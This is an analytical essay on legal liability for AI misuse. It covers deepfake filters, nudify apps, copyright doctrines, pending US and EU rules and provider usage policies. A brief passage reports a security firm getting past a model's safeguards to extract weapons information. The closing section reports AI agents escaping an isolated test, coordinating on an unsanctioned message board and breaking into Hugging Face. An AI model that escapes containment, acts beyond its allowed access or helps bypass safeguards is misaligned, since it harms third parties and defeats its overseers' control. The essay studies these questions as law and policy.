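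That refinement matters for deliberate misuse. The useful comparison is how much harm each party would prevent, and at what cost, if the law gave it a duty. On a simple reading, the user can always prevent the harm most easily, by not asking. But users who mean to do harm don't respond much to liability unless they expect to be caught, and many could not pay. Punishing them is fair, but most of the pictures would still exist.

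In an invented example, a hosted model, a released model and a nudify app (one made to undress people in photographs) each produce 100,000 intimate fakes of real people a year. Each fake does $500 of harm, and each lawful picture is worth $2 to the person who wants it. When a service refuses to make a fake, the person who asked has an even chance of getting it elsewhere.

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Fakes prevented | Harm avoided |
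|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the hosted model | Filter on requests and pictures | $1.1 million | 45,000 | $22.5 million |
| Developer of the released model | Remove nude images from the training data | $4 million | 5,000 | $2.5 million |
| Website that distributes altered copies of the released model | Take down copies altered for undressing people | $0.1 million | 20,000 | $10 million |
| Owner of the nudify app | Close it | $0.01 million | 50,000 | $25 million |

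The hosted model receives ten million requests a year. Its filter stops 90% of the harmful ones, and half of the people it stops go elsewhere. The filter costs $1 million to run. It also wrongly refuses 0.5% of the 9.9 million ordinary requests, which costs those users about $99,000. The filter is worth having if each fake does at least $25 of harm.

The developer of the released model has only one chance to act, which is to clean the training data. Cleaning makes the model worse at some lawful pictures, and strangers then retrain the model and share copies that undo the work. At these numbers, cleaning the data would be worthwhile only if each fake did more than $800 of harm. The website that distributes the altered copies can do far more for far less money, so it should have the duty. Only 5,000 of the nudify app's 105,000 requests are lawful, so society would lose almost nothing if the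 app were closed.

For three of the four parties, the copyright tests would give roughly the same result as a cost-benefit test. The nudify app's maker would be liable because the app has no significant lawful use, and whoever altered the copies would be liable because they made them for misuse. The developer of the original model would not be liable. The results differ for the company that hosts a model. Its model passes the Sony test, so the company would owe nothing unless it promoted the fakes, even though a $1.1 million filter would avoid $22.5 million of harm. This is a large difference because most people use hosted models.

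The answer for the released model depends on the kind of harm. A $4 million precaution against a biological attack that would do $10 billion of damage pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the attack by one in 2,500. A developer might reasonably publish a model that can draw nudes and decline to publish one that is good at designing pathogens.

All these figures are guesses, and the parties in a real case would dispute each one. Judges would have to put a price on a humiliating picture, which is unpleasant and imprecise. But a court that excuses the provider without estimating the harm still treats that harm as smaller than the cost of the filter.

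### The case against wider duties

The most immediate drawback of a wider duty is needless refusals. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about dangerous drug combinations, and one of them goes on to poison someone, causing $1 million of harm. If the answer is worth $200 to each of the others, answering everyone does about $2 million of good. A provider that earns a few cents per answer and must pay for every poisoning will refuse all 10,000, even though answering them does more good than harm.

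This is a stronger objection to strict liability than to negligence, because a court applying negligence can weigh the benefit to the other 9,999 people. Ohm has recommended strict liability for AI developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Limiting the rule to such harms reduces the problem, but the drug questions show that it doesn't remove it.

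Wider duties also mean more surveillance. A provider can't act on a pattern of requests without keeping and analysing conversations, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. A duty to exclude repeat abusers could require identification from everyone, since abusers can otherwise quickly open new accounts. That would reduce honest users' privacy and create a database that thieves could steal. The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs illustrates what can happen to conversations once a company has kept them.

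Some precautions require storing much less data. A filter can check a picture without storing it, and a provider can keep a short record of refused requests for abuse images and nothing else. Legislators who want wider duties could considerably weaken the objection by specifying the minimum a provider must keep.

Filters cost small developers the most per user. A $1 million filter costs ten cents per user for a company with ten million users, but $100 per user for one with 10,000. The EU's AI Act addresses this partly by tying some duties to the scale of training. Sadeddine and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and then imposes extra duties on risk analysis, testing and cybersecurity. This threshold suits dangers that grow with a model's ability, but it does not help against nudify apps, which can do great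 harm using small models.

Released models are the hardest case for either side because the same kind of model can help both defenders and attackers. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have urged policymakers not to ban them because they improve defence and transparency, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. The same article reports that Mindgard, a British security firm, got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A duty to maintain control after release would in practice be a ban on release, so a legislature should impose it only for abilities dangerous enough to justify a ban.

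### Four options for the courts

In 2024, Lee and colleagues identified four ways American courts could handle copyright, and these options also make a useful scale for misuse in general.

At one extreme, courts could hold that nothing a generative model produces infringes copyright. Lee and colleagues doubt that this would last, because companies would add a generative step to other products to avoid liability for copying protected works. The equivalent misuse policy would hold nobody responsible for any output, which would invite similar abuse.

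Courts could instead hold only users liable, and only when they make some external use of an output. They would then treat the model as a creative tool like Photoshop, under a strong version of the Sony rule with an exception for systems designed to infringe. Lee and colleagues admit that this could be unfair to a user who receives a memorised passage through no fault of their own, and suggest that providers could cover such users' losses. Lyons's principle would have much the same result, and would leave nobody responsible for a false accusation about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

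A third possibility is notice and removal, in which a provider is protected from liability until it learns of particular infringements and must then act. Lee and colleagues expected courts to drift towards this approach because lawyers have worked with similar rules for websites for two decades. But a notice about a chatbot concerns future outputs, each of which may resemble the work in a different way. Social networks can recognise near-copies of known pictures by comparing digital fingerprints, but this solves only part of the problem. A model whose weights have been released has no filter at all, and nobody has a reliable way to remove one work's influence from the weights without retraining the model.

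Judges would then have to choose between sympathising with the developer of a released model, and excusing it under the Sony rule, or holding it responsible for choosing to mix infringing and lawful material inseparably. Lee and colleagues predict that the stricter choice would split the industry between hosted models, which could be trained on unlicensed works if they had guardrails, and downloadable models, which would have to rely mainly on works in the public domain or under open licences.

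In the most extreme case, courts could decide that the models themselves infringe, and developers would then need a licence for everything they train on.

Cox has since moved American law part of the way towards the second option. Lee and colleagues identified three legal routes to notice and removal, and Cox closed the one based on providers' indirect liability. A court could still make fair use depend on reasonable precautions, or find a company directly liable and order it to stop only the infringements it knows about. The fourth option also remains possible, because Cox doesn't concern a company's own copying.

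Notice and removal is harder outside copyright. When the MP Jess Asato asks xAI never to generate her again, a filter that recognises known pictures won't help, because each new fake is a new picture. xAI would have to recognise her face, and to do that for everyone who asked, it would need a database of their faces, which creates a privacy problem.

### Who has the duty under current rules

Legislators have not waited for the courts to choose, and they have divided the duty in several different ways.

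| Rule | Who has the duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate fakes; platforms that host them | In force; removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU ban on intimate deepfakes | Companies that supply the systems; those who use them | Deadline for compliance was 2 December 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
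| Minnesota's nudify law | Companies behind nudify apps | Enacted |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Senate proposal |

The Take It Down Act holds the user mainly responsible. It criminalizes using an online service to knowingly publish an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, and separate provisions protect children. Someone who asked @Grok for such a picture in a public thread fits that description fairly well, even though X's own account posted the result. Platforms built around users' posts must remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The Act doesn't require a company to prevent its model from making the picture, although prevention is easiest at that step.

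The EU's ban reaches that step. Under the deal negotiators reached in May 2026 to amend the AI Act, it covers sexual images of children and intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban applies to systems whose purpose is to create such material, which resembles the copyright test for a tailored service. It also applies to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such material, so a careless provider can breach it unintentionally. People who use a system to make the images also break the ban. Of these rules, the ban comes closest to the cheapest-preventer approach, though much depends on which measures regulators accept as reasonable.

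The EU's code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter requires signatories to adopt proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs and to ban infringing uses in their terms. A developer that releases its model openly need only warn users in the documentation, because it has little control over the model afterwards. A separate safety chapter covers the most capable models and the gravest risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code at all.

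Minnesota's law bans nudify apps (Lieff Cabraser, 2026). These apps are the easiest target because banning them takes so little away from lawful users. A version of the bill that state senators debated in 2025 would have fined companies up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, so twenty pictures could have cost a company $10 million. Fines that large make sense for an app made only to nudify pictures, but they would probably drive a general image editor out of the state if its filter failed once in 10,000 attempts.

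In Washington, the debate has shifted from images to agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it, but LaCasse described only plans to introduce it. It has not become law, and any bill Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse.

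Hawley wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call reported. The terms 葉 sets out are stricter on developers. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face both for lacking reasonable safeguards if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they nearly always know. The case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a negligence standard that could carry a prison sentence.

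The proposal therefore puts a heavier duty on the maker than on the user, the reverse of Lyons's principle. Its supporters argue that liability would give the companies more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That seems right for a hosted agent. For a downloadable one, the bill's effect would depend on whether a safeguard that strangers can remove can count as reasonable. Criminal penalties are also hard to justify for carelessness alone, and a fine or damages would create most of the same incentive.

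Other proposals rely on civil lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let federal and state attorneys general and private people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That would help people who never agreed to any terms of use, such as the women in Grok's pictures.

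A different proposal fits better for harms that money can't repair. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A regulator could use that power before anyone was hurt. The White House has so far preferred promises. At the end of September, AI executives signed commitments there that President Trump called "morally binding", so nobody can sue over them.

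### Two providers' usage policies

Providers' rules already depart from the copyright tests, mostly in sensible ways. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 and OpenAI's of October 2025 both prohibit sexual material involving children, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and intimate images of people who have not consented. These bans apply no matter how large the share of lawful use is. The companies ranked harms by severity, which the Sony test doesn't do.

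On adult material, Anthropic prohibited sexually explicit content in general, while OpenAI's list named sexual violence and non-consensual images. A blanket ban is much easier to enforce, because the model never has to determine whether a person is real or has consented, but it also blocks lawful requests from novelists and other adults.

Both policies allow some uses only for certain purposes or when certain people are involved. Anthropic allowed security testing that a system's owner had authorised, and required a qualified professional to review outputs in fields such as law and medicine. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional, and national-security work without OpenAI's approval. However, users can lie about meeting these conditions. A provider can accept a stated purpose when a lie would do little damage, as with most legal questions. For more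 dangerous abilities, it needs to check, as Anthropic does when it vets the organisations that use Mythos.

Anthropic said it may throttle, suspend or terminate access, and OpenAI said that people who break or get around its rules may lose access. Neither said how many violations would close an account. That is generally fair, because a fixed number would tell abusers how many attempts they can make. But this reason is weak for abuse images of children, where the number could be very low and the company could say so. Vague terms also give a court little to judge a provider by, apart from how it treated other accounts.

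### Harm that nobody asked for

All of this assumes a user who wanted something harmful, or at least asked a question. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing advanced models in a supposedly isolated environment when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that METR, an independent evaluator, found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 carried out the attack. They did so without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

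California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No ruling has been reported.

Neither copyright test applies here, because both presuppose another wrongdoer and there was none. OpenAI sold nothing to a customer who misused it, so there is no product with lawful uses to protect, and there was no user to induce. OpenAI also cannot rely on its terms of service, and the only person it could share blame with would be one of its own employees.

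Who could have prevented the attack with the least effort is an easier question. OpenAI chose the task, the number of agents and how to contain them, and could have monitored the message board. Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws the agents exploited, as OpenAI may argue, but Hugging Face didn't know about the test. Existing negligence law can handle this if California shows that the escape was foreseeable and that reasonable containment would have prevented it.

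Criminal law fits less well, because prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the break-in. The Hawley-Murphy bill, partly an attempt to fill that gap, would cover a developer whose agents hack during a test if the safeguards were unreasonable. It could not apply to what happened in July, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the act. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation for frontier developers. That power could have helped while the 700 agents were still at work, but only if someone had noticed them in time.
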